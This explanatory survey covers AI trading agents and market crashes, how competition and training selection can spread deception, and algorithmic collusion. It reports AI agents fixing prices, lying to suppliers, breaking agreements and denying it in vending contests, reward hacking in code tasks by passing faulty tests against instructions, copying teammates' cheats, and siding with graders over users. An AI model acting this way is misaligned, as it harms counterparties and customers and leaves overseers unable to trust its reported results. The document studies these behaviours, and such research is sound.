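On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the event in *The Flash Crash* using records of every trade in the E-mini, a heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500. The records included the accounts on both sides of each trade. They took the sequence of events from the US regulators' joint report.

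At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund group started to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's volume, whatever the price. Under such a rule, selling can raise volume, which then triggers more selling. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 40,000, the program sells 3,600, even though no new long-term buyer has appeared.

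The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon rose, and by 3:08 it had nearly returned to where it started. Some individual shares and funds had larger price swings, with over 20,000 trades across more than 300 of them taking place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

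Kirilenko and colleagues focused on the 16 most active high-frequency traders, which normally account for about a third of E-mini volume. These traders bought and sold all day but together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The slower market makers never held more than 1,500. As the price fell, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, which was too many for traders with such small limits to absorb. Just before the pause, the high-frequency traders also sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, while the price dropped further.

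Kirilenko and colleagues measured how the group's holdings moved with the price from second to second during the crash on 6 May, and found no significant change from the three days before. The traders don't seem to have panicked or malfunctioned, since they had traded the same way on 3 May, when markets were orderly.

The Flash Crash was therefore different from August 2007. The selling pressure came mainly from one very large order, and the high-frequency traders had no large shared portfolio that lenders could force them to sell. They shared a habit of getting rid of contracts quickly. That works while buyers and sellers roughly balance, but when they don't, everyone tries to pass on contracts that nobody wants to keep. The five-second pause also suggests that feedback between programs was the main problem. It gave buyers time to return, but it would have done little for a fund in August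 2007 whose lenders still wanted their money.

Kirilenko and colleagues had data on completed trades but not on withdrawn orders, so they could not see the buy orders disappear. They also caution that prices and holdings affect each other, so their measurements don't show which caused the other to change.

### LLM traders with true and false information

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM traders in good and bad conditions. The researchers first measured how alike different models are. Seven LLMs each decided how much to buy or sell in 64 scenarios, which varied the gap between price and fundamental value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. For each model, the researchers averaged five answers per scenario, estimated how strongly the answers depended on the gap, and subtracted the part due to the gap. If a model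 buys 20 units because a share is 20 below its value, and 5 more because the price has been rising, only the 5 remain.

They compared these remainders for all 21 pairs of models and found them more alike in more capable pairs. A pair's average capability and whether both models came from the same company together explained 58% of the differences in correlation when they measured capability by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The two factors explained 48% when they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. Coming from the same company made no significant difference.

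Averaging over more models cut the variance in the remainders by only about half, from 0.021 for a single model to a floor of 0.010. On those figures, averaging an unlimited number of such models would reduce the variance only as much as averaging 2.1 independent ones.

The second experiment was a simulated market for one asset. Its fundamental value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and dropped to 90 after two-thirds. Some of the traders were copies of one LLM and the rest traded at random. The LLMs saw current and recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and a slightly noisy estimate of the fundamental value. Ross and colleagues raised the share of LLM traders in steps and ran each version five times.

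With all three models tested, prices came closer to fundamental value as the share of LLM traders rose. The table shows the markets where every trader was an LLM.

| Model | Extra units ordered when the gap widens by 1 | Average distance of price from value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, produced the least accurate prices because it traded the most cautiously. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, but the order makes sense, because when everyone has a good estimate of the value, the market gains most from traders who act on it forcefully.

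Then Ross and colleagues gave every agent false commentary. In each round, all eight comments claimed that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. The pricing error now grew as LLMs replaced random traders, and in markets made up entirely of LLMs it reached five to seven times the error with random traders alone. When the eight comments were harmless and pointed in different directions, all of the LLMs' orders moved the price towards its true value. With the false comments, only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did.

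### How much does the experiment prove?

The reported significance of the link between capability and similarity is probably too strong. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they aren't independent, and the amount of evidence is closer to seven data points than to 21. Each model appears in six pairs, so if one weak model behaves oddly, it lowers the correlation in all six, and the analysis counts this as six pieces of evidence.

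It is also unclear which kind of capability matters, since gpt-5.4-nano ranks second from the bottom of the paper's list on MMLU-Pro but third from the top in Chatbot Arena. The paper lists eight models, although the experiment used seven. The strongest listed is Sonnet 4.6, so the results don't cover the leading models of late 2026.

The remainders could also be highly correlated without the models sharing mistakes, because Ross and colleagues removed only each model's response to the price gap. If analysts' views contain useful information, sensible models will all respond to them, and that shared response stays in the remainder. Weaker models may also answer more erratically, which would lower their correlations even if they had the same underlying tendencies. Still, Kim and colleagues' much larger comparison also found that more accurate models shared more wrong answers, so the general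 pattern is probably real.

The finding about companies is less informative. The eight listed models include two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. Three pairs are too few to rule out an effect from sharing a developer, and Kim and colleagues found some effect.

The market experiment doesn't directly test the claim in the paper's title. Every simulated market contained copies of only one model, so the agents would have been very similar however capable the model was. To connect the two experiments, Ross and colleagues would have to compare markets made up of different models, some with more correlated behavior than others, and see whether more correlation leads to more damage.

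The simulation also limits how far a crowd can move the price, because the price depends on the average order per trader. A thousand agents that each buy one unit raise it no more than one such agent would. Adding LLMs therefore changes the mix of traders, but having more traders doesn't itself increase their effect on the price. In the n-trader and unwinding examples, much of the effect comes from the combined size of the trades. Ross and colleagues say that the effect of population size still needs testing.

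The benefit was easy to achieve because the agents were compared with random traders, which had no information about value. Almost any program that bought below the displayed value and sold above it would have beaten them. The harm was also partly built into the test, because the commentary told the agents what to do. An agent that followed it fully would treat an asset worth 120 as if it were worth about 92 to 96. The large errors show that the commentary could move the models away from a good estimate, but they don't show how often ordinary news would do this. Each version of the test ran only three times, with one asset and one sequence of values.

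The most solid result is that the same agents helped the market when their shared information was right and harmed it when that information was wrong. Making the agents less alike would have reduced the harm, but it might also have reduced the benefit.

### What decides the outcome?

Identical agents can have very different effects depending on what makes them sell. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) asked three LLMs what they would do with 300 shares after various price moves and news reports, and simulated a market in which hundreds of agents made the same choices. A large outside sale lowered the price by 9.2% when the market had no agents. With 400 agents based on DeepSeek V4 Flash, the price fell by 17.3%, because DeepSeek often sold after a steep drop if it was already losing money. With 400 agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna, which were as similar to each other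 as the DeepSeek agents were, the price still fell by 9.2%, because Luna never traded on price moves alone.

In a simpler model from Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, two agents are more likely to lose money in the same period under stress, mostly because the model assumes that stress raises each agent's own chance of a loss. That chance rises from 60% in calm markets to 85% under stress, so two unrelated agents would both lose 36% of the time in calm markets and 72% under stress. In the model, the correlation between the agents' returns also rises, from 0.21 to 0.81, and they both lose 39% of the time in calm markets and 79% under stress. Aldridge and Krawciw chose the inputs to produce those last two percentages.

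Accurate shared information helps only if agents know roughly how far the price should move, as well as in which direction. Wang and Saxena also tried a case in which bad news was true and the share lost 8% of its value. The 400 agents pushed the price 10% to 11% below the new value, because they sold everything without regard to what the share was now worth. Ross and colleagues' agents saw an estimate of the value in every round and traded less as the price approached it.

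An investor without debt can wait out a temporary fall, but one with lenders may have to sell at the bottom. Press reports that Aldridge and Krawciw cite describe a recent example from July 2026, when AI-related shares dropped sharply and a hedge fund called Situational Awareness had to sell all its listed shares at a discount. The fund's leverage had reached as much as four times. It kept private holdings that it had not bought with debt. This case illustrates forced selling rather than a failure of AI agents, because people chose the fund's investments. It also doesn't show whether similar funds had to sell.

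A trading rule can have the same effect as a lender. Wang and Saxena gave their agents a stop-loss, an order to sell automatically once losses reached 3%. The first sales pushed other agents past their own limits, and in 400 of 450 runs the price fell by more than half. The rule was meant to limit each agent's losses, and probably would have if few agents had used it.

The remaining conditions are how much selling the market can absorb and how much of it arrives at once. Wang and Saxena varied both for the DeepSeek agents. In their market, traders who know the fundamental value buy when the price is below it, so the market is deeper when there are more of them.

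| Market | Fall without agents | Fall with 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Half as many value traders | 18.4% | 31.6% |
| Twice as many value traders | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Agents decide every minute instead of every four | 9.2% | 35.9% |
| Each agent has its own cycle of 1 to 10 minutes | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Agents split evenly among three models | 9.2% | 12.8% |

Market depth on an ordinary day is a poor guide to depth in a crisis, because buyers can withdraw, as they did in 2007 and 2010. Wang and Saxena's standard market allows for this by making each sale move the price more when volatility is high. The agents deepened the fall to 17.3% with this feature and to 13.4% without it.

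The exact percentages deserve little weight because they rest on nine answers from the model for each market situation, and the simulated market is only about as deep as the market for a thinly traded share. A deeper market would need more agents to produce the same crash. But the direction of the results is consistent, and speed had a large effect. Agents that decided four times as often added 26.7 percentage points to the fall instead of 8.1, because they sold again before the value traders had bought what they sold earlier. An agent's owner might well choose the faster version, since reacting sooner is an advantage when others are slow.

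Spreading the sales out helped even when the agents were identical. When each agent split its sale into four orders, prices fell 11.2%. Mixing three models helped somewhat less, and most of that benefit came from Luna, which didn't sell when prices fell. A mix of three models that all sold after a fall would probably have helped little, even if each came from a different company.

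## Does competition push AI agents towards deception and loopholes?

The agents in a market crash may all be following the rules. But competition could also make agents less likely to follow them, because honest work pays less as rivals arrive, which makes cheating more attractive by comparison. A loophole is a way to score or earn that meets the letter of a rule or measure but defeats its purpose. For example, a sales agent paid per order might book orders that it expects customers to cancel.

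### When does a loophole pay?

In the n-trader example, each of n honest traders earns 100/(n+1)². Suppose a loophole earns a trader 5 but carries a 20% chance of a fine of 10, for an expected profit of 3. How much the trader gains by using it depends on whether they have to give up honest trading.

| Traders | Honest profit each | Gain if the loophole replaces honest trading | Gain if the trader can do both |
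|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | −22 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the loophole takes all of a trader's time or money, it pays only when there are at least five traders. For a loophole worth L, the threshold is n = G/√(kL) − 1, which is 4.8 here. Even above that threshold, some traders stay honest. With nine traders, five use the loophole and four don't. The honest traders earn 4 each, which is more than the cheats earn, but a cheat wouldn't gain by switching back because a fifth honest trader would earn only 2.8.

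If a trader can use the loophole and still trade as usual, the loophole adds 3 whether there is one trader or nine, so crowding doesn't change the temptation. Many ordinary lies are like this. For example, a firm can falsely tell a supplier that someone else offered a lower price, and otherwise run its business as usual.

Crowding can still make such lies more worthwhile if the punishment is a ban from the market. Suppose the loophole again earns 5, and a trader has a 20% chance of being caught and losing its honest profit. A lone trader would lose 25, so its expected loss is 5, which cancels the gain from the loophole. One of nine traders would lose only 1, so its expected loss is 0.2 and it gains 4.8 on average. Competition therefore weakens any punishment that works by taking away honest business. Crowding can also encourage lying if traders need some minimum profit to survive, because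 a trader that would otherwise close has little to lose.

A loophole also becomes less valuable to each agent as more agents use it. If a loophole yields 12 in total and its users share it equally, four of nine traders will use it and gain 3 each. With nineteen traders, eleven will use it and gain about 1.1 each. Lies can lose their value in the same way, because a supplier who hears about a cheaper competitor from every customer will stop believing the claim. Agents may then look for new loopholes, just as they look for new advantages.

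These traders all calculate what cheating is worth. A real agent might do the same, but it might also cheat because its developers or operators kept whichever agents won, or because it saw another agent cheat. The reason it cheats affects what would stop it. A fine should deter an agent that weighs costs and benefits. It won't change which agents people keep unless it lowers the score they use to choose, and it may not affect an agent that copies others.

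### Suppliers, customers and rivals in a vending-machine contest

The San Francisco start-up Andon Labs tests agents by having them run simulated vending machines. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player test, in which a model runs its business for a simulated year and deals with difficult suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands. Its score is the money it has at the end. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other.

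According to Futurism, in a contest in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organized a price-fixing cartel, sent competitors to expensive suppliers, and several simulated months later denied having done so. It also sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors desperate for stock.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, had largely dropped such tactics, but that they returned in Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

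In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in a simulated vending competition. The agents knew that their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than the other models. It also made up better offers when bargaining with suppliers, ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, and put threats in business emails. Anthropic had just announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models, so good results in a developer's tests may not carry over to competition between agents.

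It isn't clear that the misconduct earned the agents more money. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, gives the final balances as about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Retail Systems says that Opus 5 won with $11,182, but according to TechFeed, that was Opus 5's average over five single-player runs. In an earlier contest, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 without deception, according to Distill Intelligence, a site that summarizes Andon Labs' posts. A few contests can't show whether honest agents generally do better, but nothing in these suggests that an agent has to lie to do well.

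The contests also don't show that competition caused the lies. Misleading a supplier or refusing a refund saves money with or without rivals, and an agent can combine these loopholes with honest trading. Breaking a price agreement does require a rival, but an agent might do it because the simulation scores only money. To isolate the effect of competition, Andon Labs could compare how often the same model tells the same kinds of lies alone and with rivals. The only available comparison is of profit. Opus 5 ended the Arena round with 37% less than its single-player average, as expected if rivals reduce earnings, but one round is a small sample.

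### When training keeps the winners

An agent can learn to deceive without working out that deception helps it. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that people select agents by their results throughout training and use. Training carries rewarded copies of a model into the next round, and a customer gives the next job to the agent that finished the last one. Platforms also cut off agents that break rules, so selection can favor honesty as well.

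Suppose a share x of a model's sales pitches contain a false claim, and a false pitch beats an honest one with probability w. A developer generates pitches in pairs, keeps the one customers prefer from each pair, and trains the model to write like the winners.

- Both pitches are false with probability x², and the winner is then certainly false.
- Exactly one is false with probability 2x(1 − x), and it wins with probability w.
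- The share of false pitches among the winners is therefore x² + 2x(1 − x)w, which equals x + (2w − 1)x(1 − x).

If customers slightly prefer the false pitches, so that w is 60%, the share grows slowly at first and then quickly.

| Rounds of selection | False pitches |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 6% |
| 20 | 29% |
| 30 | 75% |

Nobody in this example asks for false claims, and the model doesn't need any information showing that they help. Whether the share rises or falls depends entirely on w. If customers can spot some of the false claims and w is 40%, the share falls from 1% to about 0.1% in ten rounds.

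In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tried this kind of selection on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real electronics, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version and the reasoning behind it. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the simulated people thought of both versions.

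After training with text feedback, Llama's sales pitches beat the untrained Llama's 55.9% of the time, its campaign statements 54.9% and its posts 52.4%. Qwen's win rates were 50.5% for pitches, 53.0% for campaign statements and 57.5% for posts. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

El and Zou used GPT-4o to check the messages for harmful content. The table shows the share that GPT-4o flagged before and after training with text feedback.

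| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior in social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

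Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. But most of the increases are small. If each rate comes from 1,024 test messages, the number of items El and Zou set aside for each task, Qwen's misrepresentations rose from about 9 to 13. By a rough calculation, only the two changes in social media disinformation exceed two standard errors, and one of those is a rise while the other is a fall. Nine rises out of ten are still unlikely to be chance alone, although the ten cases aren't independent because they involve only two models.

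The paper's summary also makes the trade-off look more consistent than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised Llama's win rate by 6.3 percentage points raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The summary's election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales, and Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation.

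The simulated customers could not check the pitches against the product description, which they never saw, and they never received a product that failed to match its pitch. In the example above, this means that nothing pushed w below 50% for a lie that sounded good. Real sellers face returns, bad reviews and consumer law, which would probably weaken the effect for claims that buyers can verify.

### Traits that come along with success

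If a small fraction x of posts are false, about 2x of the pairs contain a false post. Choosing one version from each pair can therefore at most double the share of false posts in one round, even if every false post wins. Qwen's false posts more than doubled with both methods, so selection can't fully explain the rise if the model only learned to match the winners.

The published examples suggest another cause of the falsehoods. Training may have favored specific details because the audience liked them, and a model that adds more details will get more of them wrong. In one example, the untrained model's post about a bombing gave no death toll, while the post from the model trained with text feedback gave 80. The article reported at least 78. In another, the untrained model did not say what a watch case was made of, and the trained model said silicone, a material the product description did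 not mention.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this process mathematically. It studies reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model produces answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. Let s measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, and ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If each answer's trait score stays fixed, the average level of the trait changes by the covariance of ω and s. A trait therefore spreads if the answers that training makes more likely tend to have it, whether or not it helped them score well. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. The term (2w − 1)x(1 − x) in the sales example is the same covariance.

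Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small Qwen model that solved multiple-choice arithmetic problems. Each prompt included a suggested answer, but only correct answers earned a reward, whether or not they matched the suggestion. The equation closely tracked how the influence of wrong suggestions on the model changed during training. In a simpler simulation, a trait could not spread if no answer displayed it, so this mechanism can spread deception only if some answers are already deceptive.

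*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, developed by researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of an unwanted one. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks. If a model trains in ten arenas, each with its own loophole, a trick that works in only one arena is reinforced in a tenth of its training, while a habit of working out how the score is calculated can be reinforced throughout. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result.

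The evidence that real models learn this habit is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run. When taught that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers wanted another, later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect.

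A model can also learn to exploit a fixed scoring rule without a rival. But when models compete, no level of honest work is sure to be enough. An honest pitch can succeed alongside an exaggerated one if every pitch that satisfies the customer counts, but if only the better of two pitches counts, even a slight advantage from exaggerating matters every time.

Developers can use the same mathematics to suppress a trait. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes predictions of how behaviors would spread in training, based on how common each was at the start and how much the reward favored it. Changing the reward then suppressed faults such as excessive formatting, which are easier to recognize and penalize than a plausible lie.

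### Copying a teammate's cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the largest study of how cheating spreads between agents, with 17 preregistered experiments and 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The agents were teammates and did not compete for a limited prize, so one agent's success took nothing from the others. The study therefore measures imitation rather than the effect of competition.

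Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade trying to get around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent could honestly report the fault or submit correct code that failed, or it could cheat by writing code that passed the faulty test.

Honest work could not pass, so this case resembles the n-trader example after competition has reduced honest profit to nothing. Only 7% of the agents working alone cheated, so low returns to honest work were not enough to make most of them cheat.

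A hint that cheating would succeed had a much larger effect. In one experiment, Vaid told some solo agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Thirty of those 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that were not told this and had no earlier work to look at.

Seeing a successful cheat had the largest effect. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' work, which labeled each submission as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

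Agents seem to have copied both because they learned from the cheat how to pass and because they took the label to mean that cheating was allowed. The sentence about acceptance raised cheating without showing any method, while many agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying only from 96% to 68%.

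Honest teammates could slow the spread of cheating if they spoke up early. After the same warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% when it did.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbors' work. Vaid told one agent in each network to cheat, and no submission had an acceptance label. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but it reached only 12% when honest agents gave warnings. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating doesn't always spread when agents can see their neighbors' work.

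The habit of cheating lasted within a conversation but mostly did not pass to a new agent. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen a cheat accepted, and 32% if it had not.

About 80% of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task involved code with a faulty test. The results are strong evidence that this model copies teammates, but weaker evidence about agents in general.

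Rivals might copy loopholes less or more than the teammates did. A trading firm that finds a loophole has good reason to hide it, so its rivals may see only its profits. But those profits could have much the same effect as Vaid's acceptance label, by showing that the market rewards whatever the firm is doing. Rivals would also have a financial reason to copy, which the teammates lacked. Testing this would require an experiment in which agents compete for a limited prize and can see some of each other's methods.

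### The same temptation, very different models

In Vaid's experiments, different models in the same situation cheated at different rates, which suggests that temptation alone does not decide how agents behave. The table shows how often three OpenAI models cheated, depending on how many accepted cheats were in the team's record.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
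| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them, so it probably wasn't just failing to write a cheat that worked. Luna and Terra come from the same developer and the same generation, yet their cheating rates differed by 38 percentage points after one accepted cheat, so knowing who built a model isn't enough to predict how it will behave. But these agents had no rivals, so the results don't show how much competition would raise cheating rates. A model that never cheats among teammates might cheat if being honest meant losing to a rival.

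The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found some cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. But according to CyberScoop, more capable models were not more likely to cheat, and the researchers attributed the differences in cheating to training and alignment methods. When users challenged the models about breaking the rules, fewer than half said it was wrong.

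Which models cheat most can also depend on the setting. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.5 also reportedly won its vending-machine contest honestly, but its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed a price agreement and then broke it. A low cheating rate on one kind of task is therefore limited evidence of how a model will behave on another.

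Whether the market rewards the more honest models depends on what customers can see. Customers who know how often each model cheats can avoid the worst ones, but customers who see only how many tasks an agent appears to finish may choose those same models, because cheating makes more tasks look finished.

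## Can AI agents learn to avoid competing?

Besides cheating, agents with shrinking profits can compete less hard. In the n-trader example, nine traders who held back would earn a combined 25 instead of 9. Economists call this tacit collusion when rivals do it without any agreement or communication. Agents in the vending-machine contests proposed prices to each other, so their collusion was explicit. If AI agents can learn tacit collusion, adding rivals won't necessarily erode an agent's advantage.

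### How the threat of punishment works

Suppose two traders find a new mispricing of 10 in every round. Each earns 12.5 if both buy 2.5 units, but only 11.1 if they compete. However, a trader who expects the other to buy 2.5 units earns the most, 14.1, by buying 3.75. So in a single round, both would buy more than 2.5.

This changes when the traders meet repeatedly, because the other trader can respond to cheating by competing from then on. A trader that cheats gains 1.56 once but loses 1.39 in each later round of competition, so two rounds of punishment are enough to make cheating unprofitable. The table repeats the calculation for more traders.

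| Traders | Profit each if all hold back | Profit from cheating once | Profit each if all compete | Rounds of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 9.8 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 1 | 3 |
| 19 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 0.25 | 6 |

With more traders, each one gets a smaller share of the collusive profit and gains more by cheating, so the punishment has to last longer. Punishment works only if the others notice the cheating and later profits matter to the cheater. It also fails if the traders all know which round is last. Nobody could punish cheating in that round, so everyone would cheat in it. They would then have no reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

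### Pricing programs that learned to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs discover such strategies by themselves. Two programs selling competing products repeatedly chose from 15 possible prices. They used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each action in each situation. Here a situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, so each table covered 15 × 15 = 225 situations and had 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After every round, each program updated the entry for the price it had just charged. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried a random one, less often over time.

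Calvano and colleagues measured profit on a scale from 0% for ordinary competition to 100% for a monopolist that owned both firms. The programs reached 85% on average, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to collude.

To test whether prices were high only because the programs had failed to learn, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program responded by cutting its price too, and in most cases both returned to the old prices within five to seven rounds. This punishment made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Programs set to give little weight to future profits reached only 16% on the profit scale, and up to 12 points of that could come from the limited choice of prices. Programs with no memory, which cannot punish a price cut, also stayed close to the competitive level. These results are good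 evidence that the threat of punishment kept prices high.

### LLMs and the wording of their instructions

Q-learning programs need long training before they collude, but LLMs don't. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw its own notes and the results of up to 100 past rounds. It was told to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of its rival being a computer.

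Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions. One version told the agents not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The other suggested trying aggressive strategies and pointed out that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the one about profitability led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopolist's. The difference probably came from emphasis rather than information, because agents given either version answered, when asked, that undercutting sells more.

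The table shows averages for the last 50 rounds. The last column uses Calvano and colleagues' profit scale.

| Market | Price | Profit per firm | Profit scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | 1.47 | 22.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4, undercutting version | 1.69 | 28.6 | 55% |
| GPT-4, undercutting version, told to prefer earlier profits | 1.69 | 28.3 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2, profitability version | 1.79 | 27.2 | 43% |
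| Monopoly | 1.92 | 33.8 | 100% |

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues added GPT-5.2, which made less from collusion than GPT-4 had with the same instructions, but still far more than competition would allow. Telling GPT-4 to prefer earlier profits barely changed the result, even though that preference should make future punishment less of a deterrent. The agents may therefore not be calculating whether undercutting is profitable.

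Avoiding price wars seems to be part of the explanation. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, its next price rose by 0.04 on average, and sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The agents also reacted to each other's prices, which Fish and colleagues describe as consistent with rewards and punishments, but the reactions were weak. With the profitability version, a rival's price cut of 10 cents led to a cut of about 1 cent in the next round. By a rough calculation from their estimates, the responses over all later rounds add up to only a fifth of the original cut. At the monopoly price, a firm gains about as much from a small price cut as it loses from an equal cut by its rival, so a response of a fifth is much too small to deter undercutting.

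The high prices may therefore depend more on caution than on an effective threat, which would make them easier to bring down. In markets with one agent of each kind, the agent with the undercutting version of the instructions charged less and earned more than its rival. A firm that noticed this might change its agent's instructions. Even so, both agents in these mixed markets earned more than they would have under ordinary competition.

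LLMs can limit competition in other ways too. In repeated auctions, instructions emphasizing the benefit of low bids led GPT-4 agents to bid well below the item's value to them. In an experiment described in *Institutional AI* (2026), LLM-run firms divided several product markets between themselves without communicating.

### Two ways for trading programs to hold back

Collusion is harder for traders than for shops because traders usually can't see what their rivals are doing. They see the price, which also moves for other reasons. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates such a market, in which the speculators are Q-learning programs that are given the asset's value. The other participants are noise traders, who buy and sell at random; investors who respond to the price but ignore news about the asset's value; and a market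 maker, who sets the price. As in the n-trader example, the speculators earn the most together if they all trade cautiously. They learned to do this in two different ways, depending on the market.

When there was little random trading and prices followed value only loosely, the programs learned to punish cheating. They traded cautiously while the price stayed near the level that cautious trading produces, and aggressively after it moved much further. In the two-trader example, cautious buying raises the price by 5, and a cheat raises it by 6.25. The extra 1.25 is easy to notice if random orders typically move the price by 0.2, but if they typically move it by 5, the traders can't tell whether a cheat or random orders caused the rise.

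Such punishment requires prices that reveal what speculators are doing. But speculators' orders must also move the price little enough to leave some profit worth protecting. Dou and colleagues prove that these two conditions cannot hold together, even for fully rational traders, when random trading is heavy or prices follow value closely.

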